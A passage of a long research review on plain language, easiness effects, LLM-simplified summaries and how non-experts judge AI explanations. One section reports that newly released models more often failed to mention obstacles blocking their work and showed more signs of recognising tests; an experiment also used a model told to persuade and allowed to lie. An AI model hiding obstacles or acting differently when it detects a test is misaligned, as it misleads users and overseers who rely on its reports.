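Two of the largest experiments found no easiness effect. In one of them, *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023), 1,467 members of the German public read four short summaries of psychology papers. The researchers independently varied how easy the summaries were and how scientific their style was. Readers found both the text and its author more trustworthy when the style was more scientific. Easiness had no significant effect on either judgment, whatever the style. The experiment was preregistered, and three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2021 study that found the effect.

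Jonas and Rosman, in *Is the Influence of Author and Text Scientificness on Trustworthiness Mediated*, describe earlier studies in which lay readers found texts more credible, and were more likely to agree with them, when the style was more scientific, for example when the texts cited references or described methods. This is known as the "scientificness effect". In the 2023 experiment, style had more influence on readers who think that people should check knowledge against several sources, and on those who dislike uncertainty. Believing in checking several sources evidently does not protect readers from being swayed by a scientific style, and may even make them more susceptible to it. A later study by Jonas and Rosman (2024) found that easiness can sometimes make up for a less scientific style, mainly in texts that are not very complex.

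Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, came closer to repeating the original experiments. They had 1,192 people read a text with either more or less jargon, then asked how much they agreed with it, how certain they were of that judgment and whether they wanted to consult an expert. The harmful effects that Scharrer and colleagues had reported did not appear. Readers thought authors who avoided jargon had more integrity and goodwill, and no less expertise.

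### Why the results differ

The easiness effect may depend on how difficult the difficult texts were. In a pilot test for the 2021 climate experiment, students found the technical versions 1.6 to 2.7 standard deviations less comprehensible than the easy ones. The difference between the two kinds of film in Salzmann and colleagues' experiment was only 0.67 standard deviations. People who can barely follow a text have little reason to agree with it or to trust their own verdict on it. Much of the easiness effect may thus come from near-unreadable text, and the modest reduction in jargon that most experts could manage might do little.

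Readers may also need something to compare a text with. Schwarz et al. explain that changes in fluency influence people more than constant fluency, so the effect should be larger when one person reads both easy and difficult texts. The 2017 and 2021 studies used that design, while Fick and colleagues' participants read only one text each. If this explains the different results, a rule that made every expert write plainly would weaken the effect, because easy text would no longer stand out. But comparison can't fully explain the results, since Salzmann and colleagues found an effect even though nobody saw both kinds of film, and Jonas and colleagues found none even though their readers saw four summaries each.

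Researchers have also measured different outcomes. Jonas and colleagues asked about trustworthiness but not about agreement or the wish to consult an expert, so their result doesn't test much of the original claim. Fick and colleagues did ask about both, so their result challenges the claim more directly.

Many of the texts differed in more than difficulty. Plain-language summaries are usually a little longer than abstracts and contain more about why the researchers did the study and how it might be useful. The neuroscience experiments showed that people like longer explanations, and readers may reasonably put more trust in a summary that gives them more information. Technical abstracts have more of the scientific features that raise trust, which should work against the easiness effect. The better-controlled experiments change only the technical terms, but their results also conflict.

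The experiments by Scharrer and colleagues since 2017 had between 41 and 73 participants each, and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects. The two null results come from samples about twenty times as large. Kerwer and colleagues found the effect in a preregistered study, so it shouldn't be dismissed, but it is probably smaller and less reliable than the early work suggested.

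### Whether more agreement means more mistakes

Even if people do agree more with easier texts, this would not show that plain language misleads them, because most of these experiments did not vary whether the claims were true. They measured whether people accepted claims, but not whether people could tell true claims from false ones. Some used only invented claims. The 2022 experiment with warning labels used only misinformation, Bullock and colleagues used only information from reputable sources, and the experiments on plain summaries used real published findings.

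Suppose, for example, that people accept 50% of true claims and 40% of false ones after reading technical texts. If half the claims are true, their verdicts are right 55% of the time. Now suppose that plain texts raise acceptance of true claims to 65%. Researchers who tested only true claims would report an easiness effect of 15 percentage points, but they couldn't tell whether people's verdicts had become more accurate, because that also depends on how many false claims people accept after reading plain texts.

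| False claims accepted with plain texts | Accuracy with plain texts | Change from technical texts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67.5% | better |
| 55% | 55% | none |
| 70% | 47.5% | worse |

Testing only false claims leaves the opposite gap. Scharrer, Pape and Stadtler found that misinformation persuaded people more easily when it was in easy language, which is evidence against the first row for claims like theirs. But easy language might have raised acceptance of true health claims even more. People would then have become better at telling true claims from false ones, even though they believed more false ones.

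Some evidence helps show which row is closest to the truth. Reber and Schwarz found that making statements easier to read increased belief in both true and false ones, as in the second row. But those statements were isolated claims about geography, with no argument for readers to inspect. The climate experiment looks more like the first row, but only because the students already had accurate beliefs to check the texts against. Cruz and Lombrozo's work on jargon also gives some support to the first row, since plain words made people less satisfied with circular explanations and more satisfied with complete ones.

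These results are consistent with each other if plain language helps people reject a claim only when they can recognise the problem themselves, such as a missing step or a conflict with something they know. The false health claims in the 2022 experiment were designed to be plausible, so lay readers probably had little chance of seeing the error in either version. Plain language made the claims feel easier to read without revealing a reason to doubt them. An expert's honest mistakes may often be like this, because the expert would probably have already noticed any mistake that a layperson could see.

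The same caution applies to people's confidence. Scharrer and colleagues treat greater self-reliance as an error in itself, arguing that laypeople lack the knowledge to judge scientific claims however well they understand a text. That is a fair point about a new drug or a climate model. But Kerwer and colleagues' readers understood the plain summaries more accurately, so part of their extra confidence was justified, even if understanding a summary doesn't make someone able to judge the study behind it. To test whether the rest was justified, researchers would have to measure how well readers' confidence matched their accuracy, which again requires a mix of true and false claims.

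People also remained fairly modest. The students who watched plain films rated their ability to judge a study 3.52 out of 7, below the middle of the scale. In the climate experiment, the wish to consult an expert averaged 4.28 after easy texts and 4.63 after difficult ones, so easy wording reduced people's caution by only about a third of a point.

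## Comprehension tests and audits of simplified texts

People can agree with a text they have barely understood, so some researchers test comprehension directly. They give some people a technical text and others a plain version of it, then ask everyone the same questions about the content. Other researchers compare the two versions to see what the rewriting changed. A plain-language rule is justified only if both kinds of study give good results.

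### How much more people understand

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, a Google study with 4,563 adults and 31 short texts about medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. The researchers excluded anyone who had studied the topic. Some participants read the original texts, and others read versions that Google's Gemini model had rewritten to be easier without adding or losing information. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

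Participants who could look at the text while answering got 44.3% of the questions right with the original versions and 48.2% with the simplified ones. Those who could not look back at the text scored up to nine points lower, but simplification helped them by about the same amount.

Guessing at random among five options gives the right answer 20% of the time. If participants guessed blindly whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 30% of the answers with the original texts and 35% with the simplified ones. So even with a simplified text, they didn't know the answers to roughly two thirds of the questions, although participants on a paid survey site may not have tried very hard.

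Most of the gain came from biomedical research articles, where scores rose by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The six topics had similar numbers of participants, so an overall gain of 3.9 points implies that scores on the other two, general biology and literature, fell by about two points on average. A fall that small could easily be chance, but people still became more confident in their answers on both topics. Across all topics, confidence rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

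The biomedical articles probably had the most room for improvement. Gains tended to be larger on questions that people found hard with the original text, and the three largest gains (38, 28 and 28 points) were all on biomedical articles. However, the experiment included only five biomedical articles, with ten questions in total, so a different five might have changed the result noticeably.

Plain language may also help patients understand their own records. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues with 553 adults. Each read four hospital discharge notes (on heart failure, pneumonia, a diabetic emergency and stroke), two of which GPT-4 had translated into plain language. It reports that people understood the translated notes substantially better.

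All these questions test whether people know what a text says, not whether they can tell if it is right. In the Google experiment, the three questions with the largest gains all begin "According to the passage". Suppose researchers had asked whether, according to the AI reply about lung reduction surgery, the surgery might help. The correct answer would be yes, even though the doctor who answered the same patient said no.

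Better comprehension can still help people spot errors, and the Google figures allow a rough estimate of how much. If people can notice flaws only in the parts of a text they understand, raising comprehension from 30% to 35% makes them about a sixth more likely to notice any given flaw. Plain language would then help only if the rewritten text kept at least 86% of the flaws, compared with one third in the earlier break-even example. The threshold would be lower for the biomedical articles because comprehension rose much more.

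### Summaries that people rate highly but understand less well

Readers' ratings of a plain text don't always show how well it works. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, took 50 biomedical journal abstracts that already had plain summaries written by humans. They had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, using prompts that stressed different qualities, such as simplicity or faithfulness to the source. The readers were 150 online workers without medical training, who didn't know where the summaries came from. They rated each summary they read and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results.

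Readers rated the AI summaries about as highly as the human ones for simplicity, coherence, informativeness and faithfulness, but they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. When asked to write down what they remembered, they did about equally well with both.

Readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length, scored all six kinds of AI summary as easier than the human ones, even though people understood the AI summaries less well. A plain-language rule that set a minimum readability score would therefore have favoured the AI summaries. Readers also gave their lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries whose prompt had stressed simplicity.

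People who rated a summary more highly tended to answer slightly more questions correctly, but it was not possible to tell from the average ratings which kind of summary worked better. Those who called themselves experts on a topic did worst on the questions and tended to spend less time on the task.

Guo, Sohn and colleagues don't know why the human summaries worked better. Those summaries were shorter, which may have made the answers easier to find. The questions may also have favored them, if whoever prepared the questions had the human summaries in mind. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. None of this makes ratings a safer test of a new model's summaries, because people would probably have given much the same ratings whether or not they understood what they read.

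### What a rewrite can change

People can understand every word of a simplified text and still form a false belief that the original would not have given them. One of the biomedical articles in the Google experiment describes a disease that combines emphysema with scarring of the lungs. Simplifying this article produced the 38-point gain, the largest in the experiment. The table compares some phrases from the original with Gemini's versions.

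| Original | Simplified version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "increasingly recognized" | "becoming more common" | More diagnoses became more cases |
| "progressive" | "gets worse over time" | Nothing |
| "a lack of specific treatment options" | "limited treatment options" | No treatment specific to the disease became a few treatments |
| "prominent remodeling of pulmonary vasculature" | "blood vessels in the lungs also change a lot" | The kind of change disappeared |
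| "emphysematous destruction" | "damage to the lung tissue from emphysema" | The damage sounds milder |
| No definition of emphysema | "a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs" | Gemini added an explanation |

The first change matters most. Doctors may recognise a disease more often because they have learned to look for it, even if no more people have it. Suppose an expert claims that a new pollutant must be causing the rise in cases. The original gives readers a reason to ask whether cases have risen at all, but the plain version leaves that reason out, and readers may even take it as support for the expert's claim.

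The comprehension test could not have detected this. The 38-point gain was on a question about what happens to the lungs of people with the disease. A reader could answer it correctly and still wrongly believe that the disease is spreading.

Guidroz and colleagues had tried to prevent such changes. While developing the system, they had one Gemini model break each original into separate claims and look for each claim in the simplified version. The model also listed anything in the simplified version that matched nothing in the original, then gave penalties for eight kinds of error.

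| Type | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A whole claim is missing | 2 |
| Loss | A claim is less specific | 1 |
| Loss | A claim has lost its nuance or connotation | 2 |
| Gain | The rewrite adds something false | 4 |
| Gain | The rewrite adds something off topic | 1 |
| Distortion | A claim is no longer factual | 4 |
| Distortion | A claim has changed significantly | 3 |
| Distortion | A claim has changed slightly | 1 |

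The researchers subtracted a tenth of the total penalties from a readability score between 1 and 10. Another Gemini model used the results to improve the instructions for simplifying, and the cycle ran 824 times.

Dividing by ten made the penalties small compared with the reward for readability. A rewrite that gained one point for readability could leave out four whole claims, for a penalty of 0.8, and still score higher overall. The passages used to develop the system averaged 62 words, so four claims would be a lot to lose. Guidroz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights were a matter of judgment, and someone designing a tool for novice evaluators might choose differently.

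The penalties also don't depend on how a reader might use a claim. The penalty for leaving out "the study had no control group" would be the same as for leaving out the name of the hospital, although only the first detail would help a reader doubt the conclusion. A better scoring system for evaluators would have an expert identify the details that could expose an error, and give those details extra weight.

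People in the Google experiment did worse on some questions when given the simplified text. Guidroz and colleagues say a larger study would be needed to tell whether this was due to chance or distorted information.

### Vague words for exact ones

Rewriters often replace a technical term with a familiar phrase that means less. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) contains examples from summaries of computer science papers that GPT-4o-mini simplified. Readers from other scientific and technical fields found the simplified summary easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 comparisons, but nobody tested what they had understood.

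One of the originals describes a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences using "latent variables", which are quantities that a statistical model infers because nobody can observe them directly. GPT-4o-mini changed the term to "hidden elements". This removed a term that laypeople could look up or ask another expert about, even if most of them couldn't assess the claim themselves. Keeping "latent variables" in brackets, as the HealthTap doctor did with "pneumothorax", would solve this.

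The same rewrite turned a score of 86.6% on a measure called F1 into "an accuracy of 86.6%". F1 combines the share of the structures the program found that were correct with the share of the correct structures that it found. The new sentence is clear and specific but wrong, and a reader comparing the program with another could easily end up comparing two different measures.

In another original, the researchers used "an arbitrary threshold" to sort machine translations into good and bad ones. The simplified version changed this to "a chosen limit", which suggests that they had a reason for drawing the line where they did. "Arbitrary" tells readers that they had no strong reason, so a sceptical reader might ask whether the results would hold with a different threshold. A layperson could have understood this warning, since "arbitrary" is hardly jargon.

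Computer scientists later edited 47 of the summaries, with instructions to keep necessary technical terms and the strength of the original claims. For example, one original says that a dictionary's entries are "not suitable" for directly generating sentences. GPT-4o-mini softened this to "not easy", and the editor changed it to "not directly suitable". By a standard readability formula, the edited versions needed 13.0 years of schooling, compared with 12.1 for the AI versions. The more exact claims seem worth that small increase, but the formula doesn't measure how much harder the edited versions were to understand, and Im and Färber did not test this.

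### Lost uncertainty and missing conditions

Short words often show how sure a writer is, and a rewriter can change them without noticing. In another article from the Google experiment, researchers "examined the ability of semaglutide to decrease alcohol intake" in rats. Gemini wrote that they "studied how semaglutide, a medicine, could reduce alcohol use". The word "how" suggests more strongly that the drug has this effect. Gemini did keep the important fact that the study was in rats.

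Simplification can also weaken a claim. An article on liver disease says that certain changes in metabolism "lead to" changes in the liver, but Gemini wrote that they "can lead to" them. An expert's confident error is harder to catch when it is reworded this cautiously, because "can lead to" is true even if the effect is rare.

Plain versions also tend to drop the conditions under which a claim holds. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in people under 65 who were not taking water tablets, and the plain version says "the drug lowers blood pressure". A 75-year-old who takes water tablets must judge a doctor's advice to take the drug. They could see from the original that the trial didn't include anyone like them, and ask about it without medical training. The plain version is easier to read, but it leaves out the details that would prompt this question, which is the most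 useful one they could ask.

Generics are sentences, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure", that describe a whole category without specifying how many members they apply to. Scientists often use them as shorthand for a narrower finding. Laypeople tend to read them more broadly than researchers in psychology and biomedicine do, so a sentence that seems harmless to the expert who wrote it can mislead the public. Putting the finding in the past tense ("the drug lowered blood pressure") makes people read it more narrowly and doesn't seem to make it less credible. A plain-language rule could require this with almost no loss of readability.

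Language models are especially prone to this kind of overgeneralising. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that models summarising scientific texts often replaced qualified claims with generics. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human ones. These rates are for summaries, which have to leave things out, whereas there is less need to drop conditions in a rewrite as long as the original.

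### Additions to the original

Plain texts also contain information that the originals do not. For *PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025), reviewers with biomedical training compared 200 plain summaries of systematic reviews with the technical abstracts of the same reviews. The systematic reviews were published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Of the 2,740 sentences in the summaries, 44% added something that was not in the abstract.

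The 44% measures additions, not errors. You and Guo assumed that all the sentences were true because the same person had written the abstract and the plain summary. The figure is also not very precise, because the reviewers agreed only moderately about which sentences were additions.

Only 92 of the 1,213 additions were definitions or examples, while 533 gave background and 512 described the methods or results. Many of these details probably came from the full review, which is much longer than its abstract. An AI system that had only the abstract would have to leave them out or make them up.

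Additions can be useful. In the experiment by Guo, Sohn and colleagues, readers who thought that a summary included helpful background also tended to answer more questions correctly. But novice evaluators usually can't tell a helpful addition from an invented one. Comparing the summary with the original doesn't show which is which, because neither kind appears in the original.

Computer programs have trouble with this too. A program built by You and Guo turns each plain sentence into questions, answers them from the source text and checks whether the answers match the sentence. When it could use only the abstract, it gave an average score of 63.3 to sentences that simplified something in the abstract and 30.5 to sentences that added something. Letting it consult medical textbooks and a clinical reference work raised the average for additions to 44.6, still far below the score for the other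 sentences, even though the additions were all presumably true. Anyone who used such a program to enforce faithfulness would push writers to remove background that helps readers understand.

A simpler precaution is to have writers mark what they add to an expert's explanation. Readers would then know whether to ask the writer or the expert about a definition, and they could avoid treating a mistake in the writer's background material as evidence against the expert's answer.

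### Plain summaries that the law requires

The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors of drug trials to submit a summary of the results, normally within a year of the trial's end, along with a second summary that laypeople can understand. The lay summary has to cover, among other things, who took part, which medicines the trial tested, what side effects occurred and how often, the overall results, and where to find more information.

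Requiring specific headings protects against omissions better than instructing sponsors to write plainly. A sponsor that says nothing about side effects has broken the rule, and a reader who knows nothing about the drug can see that the heading is missing. Readers can also consult the technical summary, or ask someone else to. But a sponsor can still write vaguely under each heading. "Some people had stomach problems" is easy to understand, but it could describe mild nausea or internal bleeding. The sponsor is often the company that hopes to sell the drug, so it has a reason to choose the gentler wording.

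Catching this requires someone who can read both versions. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two radiologists in advanced training each assessed 500 AI-written summaries of scan reports, without knowing which model had written them. They rated whether each summary was free of inaccurate or misleading information, whether it kept everything in the original that someone might need to act on, and whether any added information was useful.

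This kind of check takes much less work than repeating the original expert's job, but it has a similar limit to a comprehension test. If the first radiologist misread the scan, a faithful summary of the report would still get top marks. A rule would need separate checks on whether the plain version matches the expert's reasons and whether those reasons are good.

Lay reviewers can help with the first of these checks, but they can't replace the expert. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, 11 laypeople and two assessors from Cochrane compared AI and human summaries without knowing which was which. They gave the AI summaries higher scores for information, readability and level of detail. About half the ratings of the AI summaries said the level of detail was satisfactory, and most of the others said the summaries were too superficial.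 Complaints about the human summaries were more evenly divided between too superficial and too detailed. Reviewers can notice that a summary is superficial, but they can't tell from this whether it left out a minor detail or a fact that undermines the conclusion.

### Obstacles that AI systems don't report

When an AI system reports on its own work, there may be no technical version to compare with the report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

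Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system to check a year's invoices against the bank statements. The system can't open the file for March. It checks the other eleven months and reports, "I compared your invoices with your bank statements and found no discrepancies." The owner understands every word, and the sentence may be true of the months the system checked. Plainer wording would not help, because the report omits the fact that the system didn't check March.

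This kind of omission is particularly hard for a novice evaluator to catch because the report on the invoices, unlike a circular explanation in plain words, has no visible gap. Only a reader who knows how the work should have been done, or who checks the record of what the system did, has a reason to ask about March.

Tests may not show how often models leave out obstacles in ordinary use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would leave out more obstacles in ordinary use than the results suggest. The tests could also exaggerate the problem if they contain more obstacles than everyday tasks do.

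Instructions can reduce these omissions, and OpenAI says those it added to Codex, its coding agent, do so substantially. A plain-language rule for AI reports could work like the EU's list of headings, by requiring every report to state what the system could not do, what it did not check and what it assumed. The shop owner would then see either "I could not open the file for March" or a false but definite claim that nothing had gone wrong, which another program or person could compare with the record of the system's work.

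## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI answers from explanations

The shop owner with the invoice report has to decide whether to believe an AI system, and several groups of researchers have tested how well people make such decisions. They show participants a mix of correct and incorrect AI answers and count how many of each the participants accept. This measures discrimination directly, so it is better evidence on a plain-language rule than ratings of satisfaction or agreement. But most of these experiments compare an explanation in ordinary prose with no explanation, and hardly any vary how technical the prose is.

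### Hard science problems with half the answers wrong

Palod and colleagues used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the science but could rarely solve the problems. The researchers avoided people with no scientific background, who would find every explanation equally hard to understand. A complete novice might get less out of the explanations than these participants did.

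Each participant judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. One group of 25 people saw only the problem and the answer. Four other groups of the same size also saw one of these:

- the reasoning trace, which is the text the model produces while it works on a problem;
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, by a second model;
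- a one-sided explanation by a third model, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong;
- a two-sided explanation, which gives the case for the answer and the case against it.

The last two columns of the table apply the formulas for sensitivity and the criterion to the first two.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
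|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(Working out the false acceptance rates from the paper's accuracy figures instead gives about 53%, 58%, 52%, 55% and 47%.)

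The one-sided explanation persuaded people to accept more wrong answers, but also many more right ones, so their verdicts became more accurate. Palod and colleagues nevertheless call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". Sensitivity was higher with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and it was as high with the full trace as with the two-sided explanation. The advantage of the two-sided explanation was that it didn't make people more willing to accept answers in general.

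Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them little basis for judging an answer without an explanation.

All these differences could be due to chance. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points. The gap between the two-sided explanation (46.9%) and the answer alone (54.2%) is about the same size. The main results are reported without significance tests.

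Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The next table shows how accurate their verdicts were, depending on what they had said.

| What people saw | "I know the answer" | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
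| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation. In the last column, which is closest to a novice evaluator's position, people given the one-sided explanation did little better than chance, and 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong, almost the same as with the answer alone (54.3%). Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for lay users, but in this group the full trace led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower false trust (43.9% against 45.9%). Splitting such a small sample three ways makes all these figures uncertain.

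The summary is the closest thing in this experiment to a plain rewrite. It came from the same reasoning as the trace, and the model that wrote it was told to be concise and clear. Verdicts were less accurate with the summary than with the trace, both overall and among people who couldn't solve the problem. Again the difference was small, but one of the problems shows how a summary might make errors harder to catch. In the trace, the model applies a rule about integrals and then writes, "But wait: Is that property always valid?" before checking it. The summary applies the rule without the question or the check. The answer was right in this case, but if it had been wrong, a reader of the summary would have missed a hint about where to look for the error.

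People's impressions of an explanation were a poor guide to how well it helped them judge the answer. They said the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the full trace only 57% of the time. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their verdicts were correct, because most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing explanation was apparently a useful sign that the answer might be wrong. If a plain-language rule led a model to tidy up confused reasoning, readers would lose that sign, unless the tidier version showed them the mistake itself.

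### Everyday explanations of right and wrong answers

Physics exam problems are hard to explain simply, but a larger experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used questions that anyone can understand, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They gave 308 American adults eight questions with two options each, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation by ChatGPT, links to sources, both, or neither.

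| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only Theta's answers, they accepted more wrong ones than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more natural. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5, so accuracy averaged over both kinds was slightly higher. The figures could be quite different with easier questions or an AI system that was usually right.

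People used a seven-point scale to rate how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation and no sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, people wanted to ask one after 71% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures dropped to 28%. This fits Nguyen's worry that a feeling of clarity leads people to stop inquiring too soon. It matters for novice evaluators because asking another question may be their best chance of exposing a mistake.

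Patients face a version of this problem when they ask AI systems about their symptoms. A study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University tested AI diagnoses of skin conditions on nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The laypeople had to decide whether a mole in a picture was cancerous. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the kinds of help the researchers compared included the AI's prediction with a confidence level, a set of similar images, a heat map of the important parts of the picture, and a language model's explanation in plain language.

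DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the plain-language explanation both helped and hurt laypeople the most. When the AI was right, the explanation improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and 14.6% with the prediction alone. If these are percentage points, laypeople do better with an explained prediction than on their own only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time.

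The explanations often pointed to features that were unclear in the picture. Suppose one says that a mole "has an uneven border". Anyone can understand the phrase, but it takes training to know how uneven a border has to be before it matters. Rewording the explanation in plain language can't supply that training. The physicians had it, and explanations brought their confidence more into line with their accuracy, but didn't make their diagnoses significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

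In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. People with no experience of AI whose first choice was wrong switched 76.7% of the time after a written explanation of a correct suggestion. After a written explanation of an incorrect suggestion, people with no experience switched 73.3% of the time. *When AI Persuades* (2026) likewise found that people unfamiliar with AI still place high trust in wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations.

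An incorrect explanation can do harm beyond that of the wrong answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect or misleading explanations made them less accurate, and non-experts were affected most. In another experiment, on architectural styles, incorrect written explanations also left people worse at the task when they later did it without the AI. A clear but false explanation might therefore continue to mislead people after they have moved on from the answer it accompanied.

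### Something to check the explanation against

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it didn't, or when there was no explanation.

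This is some of the best evidence in favour of plain language, even though Kim and colleagues didn't vary the wording. The contradictions were in short paragraphs that required no specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues note that contradictions might have little or no effect in a long, complex response that only a specialist could follow. A plain rewrite could make such a contradiction visible to a novice. However, the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, and there were only three, so something else about those questions could have made people sceptical. The other nine explanations for wrong answers didn't contradict themselves, so looking for contradictions would not have exposed them.

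Kim and colleagues found that giving people sources without an explanation led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This is surprising because people opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases. The links were real and relevant, and their content tended to be accurate. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if an AI system cited irrelevant or invented sources.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people without fact-checking expertise to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Participants could open two documents with relevant evidence by clicking on the same screen. For each verdict, they decided whether to use it or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more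 or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for certainty.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the system's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Sensitivity comes to about 1.0 in all three, so people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well with or without an explanation. The evidence probably explains much of this, since participants said they used it in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else. But the task was also less demanding than giving a straight verdict, because participants could choose to do more research without necessarily judging the AI wrong, and they had been told that the evidence was reasonably reliable.

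In the two groups that saw explanations, 55% and 57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without them. Some people evidently used the explanation in place of part of the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if the explanation left out a document that contradicted it. Other participants checked the explanation against the documents and noticed when the AI had misread them. One wrote that reading the explanations sometimes let them "spot errors in the AI's logic".

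People can still misjudge evidence when they have it. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so some participants guessed how reliable a document was from its style, and treated documents with statistics as more credible. Even so, these results favour a version of the rule that requires a plain explanation to link each important claim to evidence the reader can open. The lung patient from HealthTap could then compare "the surgery might help" with a page on how doctors treat air trapped under the skin.

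### Advisers who are wrong every time

A patient who uses the same AI system for months might learn how far to trust it, even without being able to judge any single explanation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with psychology students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, got about half right, and then discussed five with an AI adviser.

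The adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and was allowed to lie. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student, and Jones and colleagues counted how often the student switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students were told the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser won the fifth argument 95% of the time if it had been right in the first four, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and these figures were 90% and 89%. Although these students later rated the adviser that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), its earlier errors had almost no effect on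 whether it won the fifth argument.

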